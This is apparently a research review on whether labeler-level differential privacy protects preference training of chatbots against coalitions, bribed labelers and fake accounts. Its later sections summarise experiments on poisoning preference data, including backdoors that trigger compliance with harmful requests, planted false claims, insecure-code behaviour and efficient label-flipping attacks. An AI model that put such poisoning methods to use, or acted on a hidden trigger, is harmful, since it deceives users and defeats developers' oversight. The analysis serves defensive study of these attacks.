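The noise can be small because the average of many labels varies less than a single label. With d features and n labelers who each give m labels, the new method's error is about d√d/(√m · nε). Randomized response with the same labeler-level guarantee has an error of about d√m/(√n · ε). Having each person judge 200 pairs instead of 50 would double the error of randomized response and halve the new method's. With 1,000 labelers, 50 labels each and 100 features, the new method's error is about 160 times smaller, again leaving out constants and logarithms. It may still be possible to reduce this error, since the lower bound Zhang and colleagues prove for the error due to privacy is smaller by a factor of d.

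Dropping outliers could also remove some attackers but, as with other robust estimators, it could remove an honest minority too. If labelers split 55 to 45 into two distant groups, only about half of all pairs would be close, and training would probably stop. This depends on the threshold for how close two gradients must be. For 50 labels per person, the theorem's formula gives a threshold larger than the maximum possible distance between two gradients, so it would exclude nobody. A smaller threshold is possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its accuracy.

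Zhang and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 labelers who each gave 50 labels. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries from before and after preference training. At ε = 3, every private method they tried won fewer than half of the comparisons, so private preference training had made the models worse. At ε = 8, their method won 63% with Gemma-2-2B, up from 39% at ε = 3. It generally needed less noise than ordinary DP-SGD with clipping for each labeler. With 50 labels per person, its noise was 0.19 at ε = 8, compared with 0.75 for DP-SGD, but at ε = 1 the two were almost equal, at 2.43 and 2.40.

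These privacy levels give little protection against manipulation. At ε = 3, one labeler can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 20, enough to raise a 1% chance to 20%. At ε = 8, where the training was useful, the factor can reach almost 3,000.

More labelers would allow a much smaller ε. In Zhang and colleagues' bound, the error depends on n and ε only through their product, apart from logarithms. Lowering ε from 8 to 0.1 without increasing the error would therefore take about 80 times as many labelers, or 144,000 people with 50 labels each. That is a very large number of paid workers, but a company with a popular chatbot could recruit that many from its users.

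## Theorems on coalitions: how large a group defeats the guarantee

A small ε per labeler limits what one person can do, but the limit loosens with every labeler who joins a coalition. In the vote between styles A and B, with 550 labelers for A, 450 for B and ε = 0.1, the exponential mechanism picks B 0.67% of the time. B's odds depend only on A's lead in votes, which shrinks by two when a labeler switches from A to B. Each switch therefore multiplies B's odds by exactly e^0.1, or about 1.105.

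| Switchers | Votes for A and B | Chance that B wins | Group-privacy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550–450 | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 540–460 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 520–480 | 12% | 13% |
| 50 | 500–500 | 50% | 99% |
| 75 | 475–525 | 92% | none |
| 100 | 450–550 | 99.3% | none |

The bound in the last column is e^(kε) times 0.67%. It is almost exact for small coalitions, but it passes 100% just above 50 switchers and no longer limits B's chance. Beyond that point, only the same guarantee applied to A is still useful. With 75 switchers, A's chance cannot fall below e^(−7.5) times 99.3%, or about 0.05%.

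An ordinary majority vote also ties at 50 switchers, so privacy does not move the tipping point. It does make the probability of B rise gradually as more labelers switch. Thirty switchers cannot change the result of a majority vote, but they have a 12% chance of getting B under the private rule. A coalition that wants to be 99% sure of B needs 96 members under the private rule, compared with 51 under a majority vote.

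Reward models also cover many narrow questions that few labelers judge. Suppose only 40 of the 1,000 labelers compare answers about a certain company, and they split 22 to 18. If three of the 22 switched sides, they would reverse a majority vote. Under the exponential mechanism, they would raise the losing side's chance of winning only from 45% to 52%, mainly because the mechanism's choice was already close to random.

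### Why every useful rule can be flipped

A better private rule could resist larger groups only by responding less to honest labelers. Suppose a developer wants a rule that picks A with at least 99% probability when 55% of labelers support it, and B with at least 99% probability when A's support is 45%. With 1,000 labelers, 100 switchers lead from one case to the other. B's chance is at most 1% before they switch and at least 99% afterward, so group privacy requires

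0.99 ≤ e^(100ε) · 0.01, which gives ε ≥ ln(99)/100 ≈ 0.046.

The tie halfway between the two cases gives a stronger limit. B's chance of winning at the tie is at most e^(50ε) times 1%, because 50 switches separate the tie from the case where A is ahead. By the same argument from the case where B is ahead, A's chance has the same upper bound. One of them has to win, so 2 · e^(50ε) · 0.01 must be at least 1, and ε must be at least ln(50)/50, or about 0.078. One rule that reaches this limit exactly adds Laplace noise, whose probability falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, to B's vote count and declares B the winner if the total exceeds 500. The exponential mechanism needs ε = 0.092.

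None of this depends on why the 100 labelers switched. The developer receives 450 votes for A and 550 for B whether they sincerely changed their minds or somebody paid them. Any rule that uses only the votes, private or not, must treat the two cases alike. To tell them apart, the developer needs other information, such as login times or payment records.

Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026), in *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, prove limits of this kind for elections with m candidates. They ask how large the margin of victory must be for an ε-private rule to choose the right winner with probability at least 1 − γ. The margin of victory is the number of voters who would have to change their votes to change the winner.

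Their lower bound comes from imagining m electorates of 2t voters, each unanimous for a different candidate. Each winner has a margin of at least t, and any two electorates differ in 2t votes. A rule that is reliable at margin t picks each candidate with probability at least 1 − γ in that candidate's own electorate, and so with probability at least e^(−2tε) · (1 − γ) in every other. In any one electorate, the chances of the m − 1 wrong candidates can add up to at most γ, so

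t ≥ ln((m − 1)(1 − γ)/γ) / (2ε).

For a choice among 1,000 candidate models with ε = 0.1 and γ = 1%, any rule that elects a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first needs a margin of at least 58 voters to be reliable. A version of the exponential mechanism that Hillebrand and colleagues analyze is reliable once the margin reaches about 231. Borda count, which ordinary RLHF resembles, has a lower bound of the same form but about half as large.

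Some rules are exceptions, such as one that declares a tie unless nearly everyone agrees. The margin it needs does not grow with the number of candidates, but the rule would declare a tie in almost any real dispute about style.

Local privacy requires a far larger margin, about √n/ε even with two candidates. Ignoring constants, that is 316 voters for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. A's margin in the example is about 50, so randomized response would pick A only 56% of the time.

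Rules at the other extreme respond as evenly as possible. *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three* (2026) studies voters who prefer candidates closer to them, and rules whose outcome is never more than a fixed number of times worse than the best. If ε is at most about 1/n, such a rule must have a δ of at least about 1/n. The case ε = 0 shows why. The rule has to respect a unanimous vote, and moving from unanimity for A to unanimity for B takes n switches, so B's chance must rise by an average of 1/n per switch. If a randomly chosen voter decides, it rises by exactly 1/n with each switch. In the example, 100 switchers would raise B's chance only from 45% to 55%, but B, the less popular style, would win 45% of the time even without manipulation.

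### How δ grows with the group

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a coalition also gains from δ, which grows about 1,400-fold for k = 50 people at ε = 0.1, so a δ of 0.00001 becomes about 0.014. A common shortcut, k · e^(kε) · δ, gives about 0.07, but Vadhan (2017) points out in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* that 1/(e^ε − 1) can replace the factor k, which lowers the figure to about 0.014.

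As with a single labeler, the effect is greatest for rare outcomes. A coalition of 50 could raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most 0.015% when δ = 0, but the guarantee allows an increase to as much as 1.4% when δ = 0.00001.

Part of this growth comes from describing the noise by a single pair of ε and δ. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) instead uses a number μ, which for Gaussian noise is the distance one person can shift the result, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A group of k people can shift it by kμ, so an outcome with probability p can rise to at most

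Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Gaussian noise that gives ε = 0.1 at δ = 0.00001 has μ ≈ 0.0325. Fifty people can then raise the one-in-a-million chance to only about 0.09%. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) measures privacy by a parameter ρ that grows with the square of the group's size, and proves that Gaussian noise attains this bound exactly.

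With the better accounting, the noise added to B's total has a standard deviation of about 31 votes. B would win 5% of the time if all labelers were honest, but 50 switchers would still raise that to 50%, because they produce a tie before the noise is added.

*Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) shows that, under local privacy, protection for a group of k labelers weakens roughly with √k instead of k if they all randomize, because their independent coin flips partly cancel. For 50 people at ε = 0.1, the factor falls from 148 to about 11 if the developer accepts a δ of 1%. But a coalition has no reason to randomize. In the 1,000-labeler vote under randomized response, 50 switchers who follow the rules raise B's chance from 44% to 50%. If they skip the coin flips and send B directly, they raise it to 94%.

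### Retraining on the same people

Developers who retrain a model may reuse old labels, so each new run gives the same labelers another chance to influence a result. By the addition rule that Pai and Roth describe, twelve monthly runs at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 1.2 per labeler for any outcome that depends on all twelve models. If such an outcome starts with a probability of 0.67%, the group bound would pass 100% with five labelers instead of 51.

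Suppose the developer repeats the vote every month with fresh noise and the same votes, and an attacker wants B to win at least once in the year. With honest labelers, the chance of this is 7.7%. With 30 switchers, B has only a 12% chance of winning in any one month but a 78% chance of winning at least once in the year. Each additional run therefore helps an attacker who needs only one bad release, for instance to publish an embarrassing screenshot.

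Adding up ε is too pessimistic when there are many runs, because the privacy losses partly cancel. A hundred runs at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of about 5.3 instead of 10 if the developer accepts an additional δ of 0.00001. For twelve runs, the plain sum is the better bound.

The developer could divide a total ε of 0.1 among the twelve runs, but each vote would then pick B about 40% of the time even if everybody were honest. Building later models from a reward model that is already private uses less of the privacy budget, because post-processing adds nothing to ε. The developer could also recruit different labelers for each run, so that each person's labels enter only one run and a coalition has to place members in every group it wants to influence.

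### Fake accounts

A coalition of 50 normally requires 50 people to agree on a plan and keep to it, but one person with enough fake accounts can have the same effect. A fake account adds a vote for B without removing one from A, so it takes 100 of them to change the lead as much as 50 people switching their votes from A to B.

If accounts are free, a rule that removes every incentive to create them has to ignore how many people hold each opinion. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) considers deterministic voting rules under which nobody gains by voting twice in the same way or by staying at home. Suppose a second voter joins with the same preferences as an existing one. The new vote cannot improve the result for someone with those preferences, because the first voter would then gain by voting twice. It cannot make the result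 worse for them either, because the second voter would then gain by staying at home. So the result stays the same. The same argument applies to each further voter, so a split of 550 to 450 must produce the same winner as a split of one to one, and no such rule can treat the two styles alike.

Randomness helps very little. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) showed that if extra votes must never benefit anyone, the best rule that treats two styles alike picks the style everybody prefers, if there is one, and otherwise tosses a coin. A single dissenter among 1,000 labelers would therefore cut the other style's chance of winning from 100% to 50%.

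The prospects improve if each extra account takes some expense or effort, such as getting a phone number or passing a sign-up test. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) assumes that a voter's first vote is free and each additional one costs c, as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. Unless the vote is unanimous, the best rule for two options picks the leading option with probability ½ + c × its lead in votes, up to a maximum of 1, so no extra vote can gain more than it costs. As the electorate grows, the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

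The exponential mechanism has the same property if c is at least ε/8. At ε = 0.1, an extra vote raises B's chance by at most 1.25 percentage points, and only near a tie does it raise it that much. Somebody who values B's victory at $100 would therefore gain nothing by creating fake accounts if each costs $1.25 or more. At that cost, privacy protects against one person with many accounts, although that person's total influence still grows with every account.

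People can defeat this protection by sharing the cost of extra accounts. If each of B's 450 supporters values its victory at $100, they can buy 100 accounts at $1.25 each, or $125 in total. This raises B's chance from 0.67% to 50%, a gain worth about $22,000 to the group. Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that withstands such cost-sharing, but at c = 0.0125 and a split of 550 to 450, it picks A only 50.3% of the time, barely better than chance.

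### Coalitions of about √n voters

Research on elections, unrelated to privacy, suggests a different critical size of about √n in an electorate of n voters, so a larger electorate requires a larger coalition but a smaller share of the votes. If each of 1,000 people votes for A or B by tossing a fair coin, the winner's lead is typically around 32 votes, and 16 people switching their votes can cancel it. With a million voters, the typical lead is about 1,000, and 500 switchers, or 0.05% of the electorate, can cancel it.

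Earlier theorems had shown that, with n voters, coalitions much smaller than √n can almost never change the result, while much larger ones can almost always elect whomever they like. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) proved that a coalition's chance of success rises smoothly between these extremes for nearly all common voting rules. However, with three candidates and uniformly random votes, the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of success only at a coalition size of about 464√n, which exceeds the whole electorate unless there are more than 215,000 voters.

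*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) studies coalitions in which every member prefers the new winner. With three or more candidates and n voters, the chance that some coalition of up to B members can manipulate the result is on the order of B/√n until it levels off. Ignoring constants, that is about 10% for coalitions of up to 100 members among a million voters.

These results depend on how the other voters vote. Mossel and colleagues assume that everyone draws a vote independently from the same distribution, that every ranking is possible, and that each candidate keeps at least some fixed chance of winning however large the electorate becomes. The last assumption fails when opinion clearly favors one candidate. If each of a million labelers independently prefers A with probability 55%, A leads by about 100,000 votes, give or take 1,000, and B's backers would need to switch around 50,000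 votes from A to B to overturn the result.

Xia lets voters have different distributions and takes the worst case, which includes near-ties. When no near-tie is possible, a coalition's chance of success remains exponentially small until it controls a fixed share of the electorate. Independence is a strong assumption for labelers, who may follow the same written guidelines or react to the same news. To allow for this, Xia adds an adversary who can alter a fixed share of the votes beforehand. With this adversary, even a single manipulator's chance of success no longer shrinks as the electorate grows, at least for the common rules he studies.

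A clear shared preference among some voters can defeat even coalitions of unlimited size, as long as every coalition member has to prefer the new winner. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, assumes that a share θ of voters hold one common ranking and the rest have random ones. Suppose there are three styles, the style with the most first choices wins, and the common ranking is A, B, C. If θ is above 1/7, A's first-choice supporters outnumber everyone who prefers B to A, so B loses even if all those people vote for it. If θ is below 1/7, their votes are enough for B to win. Both outcomes are almost certain in a large electorate. Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, any θ above zero is enough to stop manipulation in a large electorate.

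With a few exceptions, the model correctly predicted which voting rules are more vulnerable to manipulation in data from Netflix ratings and real elections, although the actual rates of manipulation differed greatly between the two datasets. The model offers no protection against bribed voters or fake accounts, because they need not prefer the winner they vote for.

Group privacy needs no assumption about the other voters. If a developer with n labelers sets ε = 1/√n, a coalition of √n people can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e, or about 2.7. With a million labelers, ε is 0.001 and the bound covers a coalition of 1,000. If the labelers split 55 to 45 between two styles, the exponential mechanism still picks the less popular one with a probability of about e^(−50). With 1,000 labelers and the same split, ε is 0.032 and the mechanism picks the less popular style 17% of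 the time.

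## Experiments that attack privately trained models

Group privacy limits what any coalition can achieve, but actual attacks may fall well short of the limit. Researchers have tested this mostly on small classifiers, which sort images or texts into categories.

### Attacks on small regression models

After proving their theorem, Ma and colleagues designed what they believe were the first poisoning attacks for differentially private learners. They attacked two private versions each of logistic regression, which predicts a category, and ridge regression, which predicts a number. One version adds noise to the function that training minimizes, and the other adds noise to the trained weights.

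The attacker first chooses which k records to change. The more effective method was to find the best attack when every record could change, with a penalty on changes, and then select the k records that would change most. The attacker then adjusts those records in thousands of small steps, drawing fresh noise at each step so that the attack works well on average over the noise.

In one test with 317 artificial data points and ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to move the model's weights to a chosen target. Ma and colleagues measured the attacker's error as half the squared distance between the model's weights and the target, averaged over the noise. Changing all 317 points reduced the error to 1.20. Changing ten left it at 3.43, which they did not consider a significant effect, although the theorem allows ten changes to reduce the error by up to 63%.

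The noise also hinders the attacker, but an attacker can allow for it. Data that would have produced exactly the target weights without noise still had a cost of 2.12. The attack found data with about half that cost. Without noise, these data would have missed the target slightly, but they evidently made the weights less sensitive to noise.

Larger changes succeeded on real data. With ε = 0.1 and up to 100 of 310 patient records changed, the attack made the model classify a small group of patients with abnormal spines as normal. With ε = 1, changing 100 of 1,598 wine records (6.3%) substantially raised the predicted quality of one of the worst wines. The theorem offers no protection at that size because it allows the cost to fall by a factor of e^100.

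The attacks never reached the theoretical limit, perhaps because they weren't the best possible or because the limit doesn't account for how the learner works. The attacks came closer to the limit when Ma and colleagues kept k at 100 and raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5.

In the logistic regression tests, the attacker changed the features of records but not their labels. A labeler with a fixed batch of comparisons can change only the labels.

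### Capping gradients and adding noise

DP-SGD caps each record's gradient and then adds noise. Only the two together give a privacy guarantee, but either might hinder an attack.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, chose DP-SGD for its effect on gradients rather than its privacy guarantee. They had noticed that poisoned records tend to produce gradients that are longer than those from clean records and point in different directions. DP-SGD halved the loss of accuracy from randomly flipped labels. It also blocked an attack that used a single poisoned image to get a particular image misclassified, and forced attackers who used several poisoned images to add more. It helped even when there was too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. It did little against one strong attack on overall accuracy,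 though Hong and colleagues consider that attack unrealistic.

An attacker who expects the cap can work around it. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) first tried a standard backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds a small visual pattern to some training images and relabels them so that the model later misclassifies any image with that pattern. They trained 500 models with the poisoned images and 500 without, then measured how reliably they could tell the two groups apart, which gives a lower limit on the true ε. With that many models, the highest lower limit they could have measured was 4.54.

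On pictures of T-shirts and trousers, the standard attack never measured more than 0.11, even when training used the cap without any noise. Jagielski and colleagues then designed an attack whose poisoned records push the model in the direction in which honest records vary least. A short gradient is noticeable there because honest data hardly move the model that way. These are some of their results for a small neural network:

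| Starting weights | Noise | Cap of 0.5 | Cap of 1 | Cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Random | Enough for ε = 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Fixed | None | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Fixed | Enough for ε = 4 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

With random starting weights, lowering the cap from 2 to 0.5 reduced the measured influence much more than adding the noise did. The networks were 96–98% accurate at every setting. The formal ε doesn't depend on the cap, so two models with the same ε can differ several-fold in how much a poisoned record affects them.

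When every run started from the same weights, however, the cap alone made no measurable difference, and only noise hid the attack. This case may be more relevant, because reward models usually start from an existing language model. But the test measures only whether poisoning is detectable, not how much harm it does. Without noise or random starting weights, training runs differ so little that even a slight effect from poisoning is easy to detect.

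In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) varied the noise and the cap separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their attacker added a pattern to half the training images of one class, or about 5% of the training set. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. With a fixed cap, more noise lowered both the attack's success and the model's accuracy. Changing the cap at a fixed noise multiplier had no consistent effect, and the outcome depended on the learning rate and the variant of gradient descent. Razmi and colleagues suspect that in one case, with a low cap and small steps, the model barely learned what ordinary images look like but still picked up the repetitive pattern.

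Smaller attacks were easier to stop. When the pattern was on only 10% of the class, or about 500 images, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept the attack's success at or below 1%. The model was 88.7% accurate, compared with 91.2% without privacy. A method that protects only the labels reached 89.5% accuracy at the same ε. Razmi and colleagues suggest testing such methods against attacks that only flip labels, which would be closer to preference data.

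The protection in these results came from how DP-SGD handled this particular attack, so a better attack might have succeeded. The privacy guarantee cannot explain the protection, because for 500 images at ε = 2, group privacy allows the probability of an outcome to grow by a factor of e^1000.

The most effective defense in the study was a version of PATE, a private training method. It trained 200 models on separate parts of the data and had them vote on labels for further images, without the noise that PATE normally adds to the votes. A final model then learned only from images on which a large majority agreed, 180 of the 200 in the CIFAR-10 tests. A developer could adapt this method to preference data by assigning all of a labeler's comparisons to a single model. Ten dishonest labelers could then corrupt at most ten of the 200 votes, however many labels each gave.

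### Coordinated users

Solanki and colleagues studied groups that agree on a signal, add it to their own data and give that data a chosen label. They measured how large a group must be before the model assigns that label to anything carrying the signal.

Their theorem concerns a group that wants the model to reach particular target weights. At every training step, the group supplies data whose gradients cancel those of everyone else and add a pull toward the target. After T steps, with high probability, the distance from the target is at most

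(1 − sv)^T · (starting distance) + (σCΔ/(bv)) · [1 − (1 − sv)^T].

Here s is the learning rate, b is the smallest number of records in a training step, and σ and C are DP-SGD's noise multiplier and cap. The number v measures the strength of the pull and is proportional to the group's share α of the data. Δ is roughly the square root of the number of model weights.

The first term shrinks as training goes on, while the second approaches σCΔ/(bv). Doubling the noise multiplier therefore doubles the share the group needs for the same guarantee. The effect of the cap is less clear, because a higher cap strengthens both the group's pull and the noise. If the cap shortens every gradient, the two effects cancel out in the long run.

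The theorem guarantees the group a minimum level of success, but the group might do better by some other method, so the theorem doesn't show that privacy protects a developer. It also assumes that the group can always cancel the honest gradients, which the cap makes difficult. A group with 1% of the data can shift the average gradient by at most 0.01C, where C is the cap, so it can cancel the honest gradients only if their average is shorter than about 0.01C.

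The experiments are more informative. Solanki and colleagues used four datasets:

- For résumés labeled with computing skills, the group inserted a rare dash-like character every 20 words.
- For handwritten digits (MNIST) and the CIFAR-10 photographs, it added either a small patch in one corner or a faint grid across the image.
- For a bank's marketing records, it shifted one number in each record by a fixed amount.

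The experiments used six values of ε from 1 to 15 and groups of many sizes, with three training runs for each combination. The group succeeded when the model gave its label to nearly all test items that carried the signal. On every dataset, a smaller ε raised the critical mass, so the group needed a larger share of the data. This also held with a higher cap, a lower cap, and a cap that the training method adjusted automatically.

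At a fixed cap, only the amount of noise changes with ε, so the change in noise must cause this trend. The study doesn't isolate the cap's effect, because the comparison without privacy had neither a cap nor noise.

A model that learns less from everyone also learns less from a coordinated group, and some of these models had become much less accurate. The table gives their accuracy on ordinary test data, with gradient lengths capped at the median.

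| Dataset | No privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| MNIST | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 82% | 80% |

The CIFAR-10 model lost so much accuracy that few companies would use it. On MNIST, the critical mass rose while accuracy hardly changed, so privacy can hinder a group without ruining the model. Still, Solanki and colleagues conclude that a company relying on privacy to prevent a group from having significant influence would make its models uncompetitive.

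Solanki and colleagues regard the higher critical mass as a drawback of privacy, because workers or users whom a model treats unfairly must recruit more people. They worry that companies could use privacy as a pretext for weakening such groups, although they found no evidence of any company doing so. Privacy can also help a group, because members who are harder to identify have less to fear from joining. In a simple cost model with made-up numbers, the group therefore does best at an intermediate ε.

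A developer who uses differential privacy to stop vote-buying would also weaken, for example, a campaign by disabled users to correct how a chatbot describes them.

### Certificates for federated learning

In federated learning, each user trains a copy of the model on their own device and sends the changes to a server, which combines them. The server can cap the size of each user's whole update and add noise to the total. This gives user-level privacy, the counterpart of labeler-level privacy, and the privacy guarantee holds even if a malicious user sends an arbitrary update.

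*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) derives two certificates from this guarantee. Certificates are limits that hold for every possible attack. One applies Ma and colleagues' bound on the attacker's cost to users instead of records. The other guarantees that a particular prediction won't change.

For the second certificate, suppose that the model's average confidence over many private training runs is p₁ for its preferred category and p₂ for the runner-up. With δ = 0, k malicious users can at most divide p₁ by e^(kε) and multiply p₂ by e^(kε). The prediction therefore stays the same as long as

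k < ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε).

A smaller ε lets the certificate cover more users if the confidences stay the same, but the extra noise usually brings them closer together. If p₁ is 0.95 and p₂ is 0.05, the certificate covers two users at ε = 0.6 and would cover four at ε = 0.3. But if the noise needed for ε = 0.3 changed the confidences to 0.60 and 0.40, the certificate would cover no users.

The bound on the attacker's cost doesn't have this problem, and in the experiments it always improved with more privacy. But a model that has learned almost nothing can also have a strong bound.

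In a test with 200 users, where the model learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the prediction certificate worked best at ε ≈ 0.63. At that setting it covered up to about four malicious users (2%), and the model was 97% accurate. The best ε was about 0.15 for telling airplanes from birds and about 0.22 for judging whether tweets were positive or negative. The certificate covered fewer malicious users when honest users' data differed more from one another, which is a concern for preference data because honest labelers often disagree.

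Xie and colleagues also ran real attacks. Attackers who multiplied their updates by 50 or 100 did about as much damage as those who didn't, because the server scaled the enlarged updates back down. The bound on the attack's success was close to the actual result for small groups of attackers but too pessimistic for large ones.

The study also compared user-level privacy with privacy for single records. At ε ≈ 0.4 on the handwritten digits, Xie and colleagues estimate that the user-level certificate covered attackers with about 1,250 poisoned images in total, while the record-level certificate covered about 12. The comparison is rough because the record-level experiment had only ten users, but it supports the case for labeler-level privacy.

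A reward model that compares two answers also chooses between two categories, so the prediction certificate could in principle apply to it. But Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate the average confidences, which would take a great deal of computation for a large reward model. The certificate would also cover only individual comparisons, not the behavior of a chatbot trained on the reward model's scores.

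### The missing test on preference labels

A search of preprints turned up no experiment that used DP-SGD on deliberately poisoned preference labels, though one may exist. The GPT-2-large test by Zhou and colleagues is similar, but it added noise to the labels rather than the gradients, and the attacker chose the labels at random. Work on private alignment, such as *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025), presents private training as a defense against leaks of training data.

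The results for classifiers may not carry over to reward learning. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters both the image and its label. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that someone who can only flip labels in a fixed dataset has less freedom, and that the effect on the trained policy is harder to predict. DP-SGD might therefore stop paid labelers more easily than backdoor attackers. Chatbot users who write their own prompts are more like backdoor attackers, because they also control part of the input.

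A false preference label is harder to recognize than a doctored image. Hong and colleagues found that poisoned images tended to produce unusually long gradients, which a cap on gradient length shortens. A false preference label produces the same gradient as an honest label that disagrees with the majority. When one answer's reward is one point higher than the other's, 27% of honest labels favor the lower-reward answer, and the cap treats false labels the same way as these. In Cho and Sun's private reward model, the developer can even set the cap so high that it rarely takes effect, which would leave only the noise to hinder an attacker.

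Solanki and colleagues counted a group as successful only when its signal worked almost every time, but an attack on preference labels can also succeed with a much smaller effect on the model. Training a chatbot on a reward model can amplify small score differences. For example, a lead of 0.20 points made style A seven times as common as style B. DP-SGD could therefore prevent a coalition from reversing most of a reward model's comparisons and still let the coalition change what the chatbot usually writes.

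## Experiments that poison preference data

Researchers have poisoned preference training that had no privacy protection in several ways. A few hundred bad records were often enough to change one narrow behavior, such as whether a model accepts a particular false claim. Changing a model's general behavior required poisoning a much larger share of the data.

### Votes from one user

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open chatbot model, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. Most runs used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from upvotes and downvotes on individual answers instead of comparisons between them.

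In one test, the attacker tried to make a model present an invented animal as real. To find an upper limit on the attack's effect, the researchers first inserted finished training examples. The model then picked the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. When the attacker could only submit prompts and vote, the multiple-choice rate rose from 5% to 51% with one version of the attack and to 65% with another. Open-ended answers didn't change with datasets of up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40% from the attacker. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false claim appeared in 16% of open-ended answers.

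Other goals were easier to reach. With 200 bad examples out of 2,000, the model chose false financial news in 81% of multiple-choice questions and wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen something a model already does occasionally than teach it something new. If so, this kind of attack is more likely to make a model write insecure code than to teach it about invented animals.

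The choice of training method also seems to matter. When the researchers repeated the animal test with DPO, the false claim reached only about 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. They describe these effects as comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below 65%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of the attacks, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the attacks.

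### Reversing labels in a fixed dataset

A paid labeler with a fixed batch can only reverse labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* works out what one reversed label does to DPO when the model scores answers by a weighted sum of features. Let v be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let σ(z) be the probability that the current model gives to the winner. The gradient of the loss is

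−β(1 − σ(z))·v for the honest label, and β·σ(z)·v for the reversed one,

where β is a constant that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. The difference is always βv, whatever the model currently believes.

An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts, then look for a set of flips whose effects add up to the desired change. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard in general, but a simple greedy method found 7 flips among 50 comparisons in well under a millisecond. In a larger test, the researchers hid 10 flips among 401 comparisons. In both tests, they picked the flips first and then checked whether the method could recover them from their combined effect, so the results don't show how many flips a real attacker would need.

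The paper also proves that the attacker must flip at least ‖g‖/(2β) labels to make training end at a chosen target policy, where g is the gradient of the honest loss at that policy. The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so ‖g‖ usually grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. For example, if the gradient averaged over the honest comparisons has norm 0.02β, the attacker must flip at least 1% of the labels, regardless of the dataset's size.

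### Poisoning several stages of training

Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune the model on written examples of good answers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data for both stages, using Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a certain phrase, but refuse them as usual otherwise.

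On the smallest model, clean DPO training after fine-tuning removed the backdoor created by poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples. Poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data and none of the refusal examples gave an attack success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the DPO data raised the success rate to 100%. A larger attack, which poisoned 2% of the refusal examples but only 0.5% of the DPO data, reached 60.8%.

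Sanderson and colleagues treat poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference data as the same budget as poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone, but the split attack needs fewer records. There were only 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is about 22. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) counted 42,537 comparisons in the part of Anthropic's public dataset that supplied the preference data. If Sanderson and colleagues used all of them, the split attack took about 450 poisoned records and the DPO-only attack about 640.

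The attack depended more on poisoning both stages when the developer trained a reward model and then used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Poisoning either the fine-tuning data or 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect by itself. Poisoning both worked on the larger models but failed on the smallest, even when 10% of the comparisons were poisoned. A clean DPO stage between fine-tuning and PPO largely removed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, but a backdoor planted during DPO survived PPO with a poisoned reward model.

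Private preference training would not protect against an attack on the earlier stage. Its guarantee limits how much dishonest labelers can change the result of preference training from a given starting model, but that model may already contain a backdoor. In these experiments, training on honest labels removed the backdoor. Private training might remove it less thoroughly, because the noise also weakens what the model learns from honest labels, but nobody seems to have tested this.

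### Earlier attacks and well-chosen labels

Hillel and colleagues point out that studies from 2024, such as *Best-of-Venom* and *PoisonBench*, typically gave the attacker control of both prompts and answers. Rando and Tramèr's research on backdoors in RLHF with PPO suggested that an attacker needed to poison about 4% of the data. Pathmanathan and colleagues then showed that 0.5%, or about 212 comparisons, could be enough for DPO if the attacker chose them well.

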